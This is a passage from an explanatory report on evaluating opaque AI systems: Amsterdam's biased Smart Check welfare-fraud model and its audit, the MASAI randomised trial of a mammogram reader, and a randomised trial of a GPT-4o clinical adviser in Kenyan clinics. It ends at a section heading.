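The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag those with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

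The caseworkers' decisions were biased too, but in the opposite direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Guo and colleagues note that organisations rarely test their existing process like this before they introduce a model. Without that test, the city would not have known whether the model was less fair than the process it was meant to replace.

To reduce the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had been worth investigating and more to those who had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants.

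Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data contain 100 people from each group, and that 60 of the non-Western applicants and 40 of the Western applicants were worth investigating. If each of those 60 counts as 0.83 of a person and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants counts as 1.25, the non-Western group is evenly split. The Western group is also evenly split if the 40 worth investigating count as 1.25 each and the other 60 as 0.83. The model is then less likely to give points for inputs that mainly indicate where somebody comes from.

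After the correction, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning took the results as a sign that the project could continue.

However, the correction substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and the correction widened that gap too. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. This was close to what de Zwart had warned about, since a correction for one group had made things worse for another.

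### The live pilot

The city then ran a pilot in which a flag could lead to a real investigation. The sources give different dates for it. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023, Çapkurt and openresearch.amsterdam from April to August, and the Algorithm Register from April to July. City council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

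Smart Check was supposed to produce fewer investigations and more rejections. It scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%), while staff had flagged about 7% under the old process. The figures aren't fully comparable, because staff still reviewed the model's flags before anyone started an investigation. But Lighthouse Reports found that investigations also increased, and that they were about as likely as before to uncover a real problem.

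Bias also reappeared, in the opposite direction from the first test. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to Çapkurt and openresearch.amsterdam, the city concluded that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process, but the city could not determine whether the model discriminated. The journalists' analysis used the city's data, so the disagreement is probably about what to count and what to compare it with.

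The pilot was badly suited to showing whether the model screened applications better than caseworkers did. According to Guo and colleagues, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register supports Lighthouse's account, because it describes staff checking applications that the model had already flagged. The city could have compared them directly by randomly assigning half the applications to caseworkers and half to the model.

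The pilot was also too small to establish a moderate bias. Suppose half the applicants were women and half the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% gap would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model were unbiased, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six. The journalists may be right that the model was biased against women, but the city was reasonable to call the evidence inconclusive.

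In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a model that turned out to be very biased. Members of the project team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

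### Why the results changed

The extra flags most likely arose because the training data was very different from the applications the model had to screen. The training cases came from investigations, which staff had started only when something looked suspicious, so more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy". In the pilot, the model screened every application, including the large majority that staff would have passed without investigating.

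The invented model with a 60% hit rate and a 30% false positive rate shows how much this matters:

| Per 100 applications | If 50 are worth investigating | If 7 are worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 30 | 4.2 |
| Wrongly flagged | 15 | 27.9 |
| All flags | 45 | 32.1 |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | **67%** | **13%** |

The model tells the two kinds of application apart equally well in both columns, but its flags become much less reliable because there are many more applicants it could flag by mistake. The 7% is the share that staff flagged, so the true share may be higher or lower. If it were 3%, the Participation Council's figure for fraud, only about 6% of the flags would be correct.

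Smart Check did better than that, since its investigations found problems about as often as the caseworkers' had. But Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for real applications, and says the city could easily have raised it. With a higher threshold, the model would have wrongly flagged fewer applications but missed more that contained errors.

The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. The different base rates would, if anything, have had the opposite effect. In the earlier data, equal false positive shares meant that non-Dutch applicants had a higher false positive rate. If those rates had stayed the same in the pilot, where far fewer people were worth investigating, the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants.

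Chance is one possible explanation. Another is that the correction went too far for the people who applied in 2023, who may have differed from earlier applicants. A third is that the staff who reviewed the flags were quicker to agree that a non-Dutch applicant needed investigation. Fewer of those flags would then count as wrong, and the model would appear biased against the Dutch. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

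### An audit without access to personal data

Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates welfare algorithms, asked Amsterdam for its documents, code and data in January 2023. It had fought for more than a year to obtain such material elsewhere, but Amsterdam complied immediately, releasing its documentation and several versions of the model. European data protection law prevented the city from releasing applicants' records.

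The journalists needed those records to check the city's claims, so they designed tests that the city ran on its own computers. The city returned only totals, such as how many men the model had flagged correctly and incorrectly. The totals covered eight characteristics, including gender, nationality, age and parenthood. They included results for the training, first test and pilot data, and for the model before and after the correction. The work took eight months. Casper and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement for auditing AI companies.

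The audit confirmed the bias in the first model and the effect of the correction. It also revealed the bias against parents, which the city's own tests had missed. An outsider can help by asking about a group the developer did not think of.

Remote access also has drawbacks, since the journalists had to trust that the city ran the tests properly and didn't invent the numbers. They saw no sign of fabrication, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. Lighthouse Reports was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. The city could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall findings were the same, but an auditor can't trace a small discrepancy to its source without access to the records.

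The auditors also couldn't answer de Zwart's question about combinations from totals for one characteristic at a time. A model could treat women and migrants fairly on average and still wrongly flag too many migrant women. To check for this, the auditors would have had to request totals for each combination, and some of these groups might have been so small that the totals would be unreliable or compromise people's privacy.

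The journalists published their findings in June 2025, a year and a half after the pilot ended, so the audit played no part in the decision to stop, though it let outsiders check that decision.

### Whether the pilot should have happened

One view is that the safeguards worked. The city tried the model on a limited number of people, found that it didn't meet its goals, and abandoned it before it could affect many more. In Rotterdam, by contrast, officials told the journalists that they had never tested whether their model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

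The opposing view is that Smart Check should never have reached real applicants. The Participation Council had called for an end to the project more than a year before the pilot, and de Zwart told the journalists that the city had used every recommended tool on a fundamentally bad idea. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, worried that all the procedures had distracted the city from political questions, such as whether to profile applicants at all, which can't be settled by testing for bias or improving the model.

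Ending the pilot left bias in the welfare system, because the city returned to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to them was also a choice. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its staff but, as of mid-2025, had postponed it several times. The city said it ended the project because it could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt says nobody ever can, and she thinks the real question is how much bias is acceptable.

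The evidence suggests that the city had good reason to test the model but moved to live use too early. The existing process was unfair, and more than half of investigations found nothing. But the city knew that over half its training cases were worth investigating, while staff flagged only about 7% of applications. Before the pilot, it could have counted how many incoming applications scored above the 0.56 threshold and raised it. It could also have spent the extra 12 months the team wanted on another test without consequences for applicants, like the one in 2022. That would have taken investigators' time, but it would have produced more evidence about bias without subjecting anyone to a home visit because of a faulty score.

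### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for welfare as high-risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main duties, which also apply to recruitment software. A high-risk system must log its operation and be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Its developer must manage risks, ensure that the data are suitable, and give the organisation using the system enough information to interpret its output.

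Amsterdam had already done much of this voluntarily. The Act's duty on data is the most relevant to Smart Check's failure, because the training cases did not represent the applications the model would screen. The Act doesn't prescribe a measure of fairness, so a city would still have to choose between the false positive share and other measures.

Article 60 of the Act covers tests of high-risk systems on real people before release. The developer must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, which in some countries is automatic if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.

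Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Amsterdam included everyone who did not opt out. Under Article 60, it would have had to ask applicants first, and those who agreed might have differed from those who refused. People who depend on the city for their income may also not feel free to say no.

The high-risk duties were due to apply to uses such as welfare screening from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month. For AI built into regulated products, the duties now start in August 2028. Until December 2027, a city that introduces a model like Smart Check must comply with data protection and anti-discrimination law, but not with the Act's requirements on training data, logs and human oversight.

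## An opaque mammogram reader tested in a randomised trial

Transpara is a commercial AI system that looks for breast cancer in mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Nobody could follow its calculation, but researchers in southern Sweden compared it with the usual way of reading mammograms in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. Amsterdam, by contrast, could read its model but never compared it fairly with its caseworkers.

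European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. Many countries have too few breast radiologists to keep up double reading. The MASAI researchers wanted to know whether an AI system could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

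### How the system divides the work

Transpara uses deep neural networks. Its maker, the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The training data included earlier mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed. The company keeps the source code secret.

In the trial, the AI-supported process had four steps:

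1. The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The maker had set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the system marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists first read the image without the marks and then switched them on.
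4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could refer difficult cases to a joint meeting. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, their instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists saw the risk score before they read the image. The researchers wanted the score to influence them, so that they would recall fewer healthy women when it was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the riskiest 1%, so they did not simply follow the score.

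Like heat maps, the marks show only where to look, so radiologists have to judge the tissue for themselves.

Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the scores separated high-risk from low-risk examinations well:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
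| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

These figures include only the cancers that screening found. If the network gave a woman with cancer a low score and the one radiologist who read her mammogram missed the tumour, she would appear in the first row as healthy.

### Counting the cancers that screening missed

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Some interval cancers grow after the mammogram, some don't show up on it, and others were visible but missed. Lång and colleagues report that about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs when radiologists look back at the previous mammogram. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening.

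The rate of interval cancers is a better test of safety than the number of cancers found, because a programme can find more cancers without helping more women. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them leads to needless treatment, a problem known as overdiagnosis. Lång and colleagues point out that three-dimensional mammography finds more cancers than ordinary mammography but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers. In one case, after an older generation of detection software was introduced, radiologists found more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, but no more invasive ones. The software also caused more false alarms.

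Random assignment makes interval cancers a fair measure, because both groups should start with about the same number of tumours. If one group then has clearly more interval cancers, its screening missed more. But researchers have to wait two years to count interval cancers, which are also only a stand-in for deaths. Deaths would take much longer to compare.

### What a non-inferiority trial can show

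An AI system that saves radiologists' time could be worth using as long as it isn't much worse at finding cancer. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method meets that condition. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose a margin, the largest deterioration they would accept. Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The new method passes only if every value in the interval is better than the margin.

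This is stricter than failing to find a difference. A trial of 200 women would almost certainly find no significant difference in interval cancers, even if the new method were dangerous, but its confidence interval would be far too wide to pass.

MASAI's margin was 20% more interval cancers than with standard double reading, or a ratio of 1.20. The researchers calculated that the trial needed 100,000 women for at least an 80% chance of ruling out a worse result. The margin is a value judgement, because the researchers weighed about 19 extra interval cancers among 53,000 women against the saving in radiologists' work. A woman attending screening might prefer a smaller margin.

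### The results in three stages

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four Swedish sites, and 172 opted out of the trial. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to groups after staff had taken their images. The women and those staff didn't know who was in which group, but the radiologists did.

The first analysis, in 2023, checked the safety of AI-supported screening in about 80,000 women. The researchers could have halted the trial if AI-supported screening had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. It found 6.1 per 1,000, while standard reading found 5.1. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but estimate it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

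*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported the cancers found in the whole trial. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) with almost the same number of false alarms. The increase had been 20% in the first analysis. Hernström and colleagues suggest it grew because the radiologists had learned to work with the system, though chance could also explain the change.

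The interval cancer results came last, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with the earlier figures and with the interval cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
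| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (women recalled without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that screening found, out of a total that includes interval cancers. In the AI group, screening found 338 of 420. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

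### What eleven fewer interval cancers establish

The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers among about 53,000 women, or one fewer for every 4,700 women screened. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the standard group's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The standard group had 93 interval cancers, so the true effect could plausibly range from about 33 fewer to 17 more.

The upper limit of 1.18 is below the margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly. It would have failed with a margin of 1.15.

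The trial did not establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. If it had no effect on them, a difference at least as large as the observed 12% reduction would still arise by chance about 41% of the time. Some accounts of the trial leave this out. Lund University's announcement is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", and a Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls the reduction "clinically relevant". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is more careful, describing the reduction as non-significant. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but Gommers and colleagues present this only as a description of the data.

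The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If all of those had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. They fell by 11, and by only about 33 at the most favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding a cancer one round early can spare a woman harsher treatment, but she is harmed if it would otherwise never have been found.

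The types of cancer found suggest that both happened. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The 53 included ten triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, but 33 were grade I, the grade that usually grows most slowly. The other 23 extra cancers were in situ, the kind most prone to overdiagnosis, although there was no increase in the lowest grade of the main type. Later screening rounds should help settle the question. If AI-supported screening mainly finds cancers earlier, the women in that group should have fewer cancers left to find, especially advanced ones.

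### How far the result carries

MASAI tested a combination of one version of Transpara, one make of mammography machine, particular rules for using the scores, and 16 radiologists at a single reading unit. Fourteen of them had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. A less experienced radiologist reading alone might miss more cancers or recall more healthy women.

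Transpara performed somewhat differently in Australia. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* describes a test on past images of women attending their first screening. For technical reasons, the system could not score 296 of 7,829 examinations, or 3.8%, compared with 0.7% in MASAI. Five of the women without a score had cancer. The system gave its top score to 10.6% of the examinations it could read, compared with 7.2% in MASAI. Some of that difference is expected at a first screening, but a programme that copied MASAI's rules would need more second readings than MASAI did. The Australian radiologists also recalled nearly 10% of the women, compared with about 2% in MASAI, so an AI system could affect many more false alarms.

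Screening programmes also differ between countries. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 every 18 months to two years, while England invites women aged 50 to 71 every three years, which gives a missed tumour longer to grow. Up to 35% of the women invited to the trial had an immigrant background, but the trial did not record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the system works equally well for all groups.

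*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, compares MASAI with two trials that used AI differently. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and screening found 4% more cancers. In a Korean programme where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support led to 14% more. The review calculates an average increase of 13% across the three trials but advises against using that figure, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. A hospital therefore can't assume that another product, or Transpara used in another way, will match MASAI's 29% increase.

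### Software that changes after its trial

MASAI used Transpara version 1.7.0 throughout. The final results came nearly five years after the first woman was screened, and developers update their software far more often than that. A new version may perform better on average but worse for some women or on some mammography machines, and nobody can repeat a trial of 100,000 women for every update.

Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions of the software on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This would quickly expose a version that overlooked many known cancers, but it could not show how radiologists would respond to the new scores and marks. It could also underrate a better version. If the new software flagged a slow-growing tumour that everyone had missed, the flag would count as a false alarm because the records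 would list the woman as healthy. Lång and colleagues consider it more important to monitor the software's performance in use.

In the United States, a law passed in December 2022 allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise some updates in advance. The developer submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends three parts:

- a description of the changes that the developer intends to make
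- the methods for developing and testing each change, including the results it must achieve before release
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the developer will control the risks.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can release updates that follow it without applying again. For example, the developer of a mammogram reader might plan to retrain it on images from a new make of machine, provided it still detects a set share of cancers in a test collection. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that keep learning in use. Changes that the developer specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

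These plans make it practical to improve software without leaving every change to the developer's discretion. But a test on stored images can show only that the new version scores images well. MASAI measured how many cancers radiologists missed when using the software, and an update can change that number and still pass the test. A hospital that relies on a trial should at least know which version was tested and which version the hospital is using.

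### Whether a good trial makes explanations unnecessary

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine has never required doctors to know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors' theories about the body are often incomplete or wrong, so London trusts careful evidence that something works more than a plausible account of why it should. He would judge AI systems the same way, by verifying their accuracy for a defined task and limiting their use to that task.

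Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, but they object to the explanations themselves. Like Rudin, they point out that a heat map doesn't show what the network found in the area it marks, and add that doctors will tend to assume it was something sensible. They think explanations can help developers and auditors investigate a model's general behaviour, but can't justify a decision about an individual patient, for which they would rely on thorough validation. Better explanations would weaken their objection but not London's argument.

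MASAI is a very good example for both sides of this argument. The radiologists could not explain why the network gave a mammogram a 3 or a 10, yet the trial gives women better grounds for confidence than any heat map could. Evidence from randomised trials is uncommon in medical AI, though Sánchez notes that colonoscopy systems also have it, and researchers have tested a language model adviser in Kenyan clinics in the same way.

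The main reply is that a trial shows only that a system works in the setting where it was tested, and when the system is opaque, people can't tell which changes would break it. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but the images a network receives vary with the machine, its settings and the file format. A change of file format broke the Toronto kidney model. A network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, as in Rudin's example, might do well in a trial and fail at a hospital that labels its images differently.

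This is a strong reason not to treat one trial as permanent proof, but a weaker reason to demand explanations, because the explanations now available don't reliably reveal such faults. Heat maps did little to protect the clinicians in Jabbour's trial from biased models, whereas a silent test exposed the Toronto problem. A hospital adopting Transpara would learn more from running it silently on the hospital's own mammograms and counting interval cancers afterwards than from requiring an explanation of each score.

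A trial could have exposed the asthma error in the pneumonia case only by harming patients, whereas the Pittsburgh researchers found it by reading a rule. MASAI carried less risk because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram and the researchers could stop the trial early. Even so, radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI over time. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety may itself make radiologists less careful, and in an experiment, wrong suggestions misled even experienced mammogram readers.

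### Which programmes have adopted AI

Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark were already using AI when the interval cancer results appeared, largely because they were short of staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have now started using it and expects more to follow. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists' use of AI in routine screening in Germany's national programme.

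The United Kingdom held off adopting AI for breast screening. In 2021, a review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government on screening, concluded that people were still better than AI at spotting possible breast cancers. The committee explained its position in *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021), and its evidence summary suggested revisiting the question in one to three years.

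England has since started its own trial, called EDITH. It plans to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years, using four AI systems that the researchers have already tested for accuracy, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, says each centre will use one AI system, chosen at random, and compare three ways of working. In the first, two experts read the mammograms without AI. In the second, AI looks for cancers that an expert may have missed. In the third, AI first sorts mammograms by how likely they are to show cancer, much as in MASAI. EDITH should therefore help show whether the benefit depends on the product or on how staff use it, which MASAI could not.

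The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Ireland's screening service, BreastCheck, has asked AI companies what they can offer before it decides whether to buy. The service missed its target for the third year running because of rising demand and a shortage of staff to take the images. Damian McCallion, chief technology officer of the Irish health service, said patients' confidence would be crucial. He referred to the country's cervical screening programme, which lost public trust in 2018 after it emerged that hundreds of women had not been told about audits that changed their earlier test results.

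## A language model adviser tested in Kenyan clinics

In Kenya, most patients at a local clinic see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers train for about three years and often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its officers AI Consult, a language model that checks their notes during each visit. The tool is as opaque as the mammogram reader, and researchers also tested it in a randomised trial. But it covers almost any illness a clinic might treat, so success is much harder to define.

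AI Consult runs inside Penda's patient-record software. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the notes, such as the symptoms or the prescription, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell the officer can click, and red as a pop-up the officer has to acknowledge. The officer can then change the plan or leave it.

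NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit in which a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

### Adjusting the tool and coaching its users

In the first version, released in February 2024, officers had to press a button to get advice. Penda's own staff checked 100 of its answers and found none that were unsafe. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, though the panel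 looked only at the tool's longest type of answer. Some errors came from local shorthand. One officer wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model interpreted it as female genital circumcision.

Officers used the first version in only 47% of consultations during those months. Penda therefore built a second version that runs automatically, and changed it repeatedly after watching officers use it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe several of these changes:

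- Penda first planned to check the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the checks earlier.
- Red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs.
- Acknowledging one red alert could set off another check and another pop-up. Penda's engineers removed this loop.
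- Officers waited for alerts that were not coming, so Penda added the green tick.

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its officers on 30 January 2025. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. In live use, the tool became slow when many officers used it at once, a problem that earlier testing had missed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

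At first, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert whether or not the officer could see it, which showed that officers were largely ignoring the alerts. Penda judged the alerts generally sound and began coaching officers. Colleagues at each clinic presented cases where an alert had helped, and managers told officers how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. Penda also asked officers to write their notes during the visit, because advice is of little use once the patient has collected the medicine. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others.

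This score does not measure calibrated reliance, because an officer who gives in to a mistaken alert improves it as much as one who corrects a real error. The colours did carry some information about treatment, since independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34% of those that ended with a green one. But they found errors in the choice of diagnostic tests about equally often whatever the colour.

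### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared the two groups of officers across 15 clinics. They report 39,849 visits, although the counts for the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The physicians scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

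| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in March and April, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The faster software, as well as the coaching, may have contributed to the larger effect in the second period.

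When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Random disagreement of this kind would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A bigger limitation is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers for missing details, and officers who had it wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they recorded rather than in what they did. This is most likely for errors in the patient's history, which fell the most. Ratings by two OpenAI models showed a larger reduction in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

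When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond. Penda's review of safety reports found no case where the advice had caused harm. It also found one death in each group that the tool's alerts might have prevented. One patient's officer was in the shadow-mode group and could not see the alerts. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen, treated early in the rollout when red alerts did not always appear on screen.

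Seventeen of the paper's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Both organisations had an interest in the tool's success, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

### The randomised trial

A more independent test began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of the paper's authors held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

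The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who switched between the two would apply lessons from the tool to patients seen without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Staff phoned them after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. Six Kenyan family physicians, also unaware of the groups, then decided which patients had a treatment failure. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or experiencing a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

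| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Feverish patients correctly given or denied antibiotics | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and a ratio below 1 means the odds were lower with AI Consult. The true effect could plausibly range from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds, so the trial did not show that the tool prevents treatment failures.

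The officers' records were better, though. The panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and with the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But when the researchers counted particular decisions, such as prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs, or diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition, they found no clear improvement. Some of these comparisons may have included too few patients to detect one.

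The trial may have understated what the tool can do. Penda introduced no new incentives to use it, whereas in the first study the gains in diagnosis and treatment became clear only with coaching. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool in the first study and may have kept the habits they learned.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw figures show slightly more treatment failures with AI Consult, while the adjusted odds ratio suggests fewer. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but their table of patients by clinic suggests a reason. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure for other reasons, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

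In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter in both clinics but has more failures overall:

| | With the tool | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

Random assignment usually evens out such differences, but it works less well with about six officers per clinic, some of whom see far more patients than others. In the first study, Penda had split the officers within each clinic, but the trial's description doesn't include such a step.

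The adjusted figure is the better guide, because it mostly compares patients within the same clinic and limits the influence of any one busy officer. The researchers also report that the results leaned in the tool's favour at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this adds less support than it seems to, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. Accounts of the trial have used different figures. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which it said was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

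### What officers did with serious alerts

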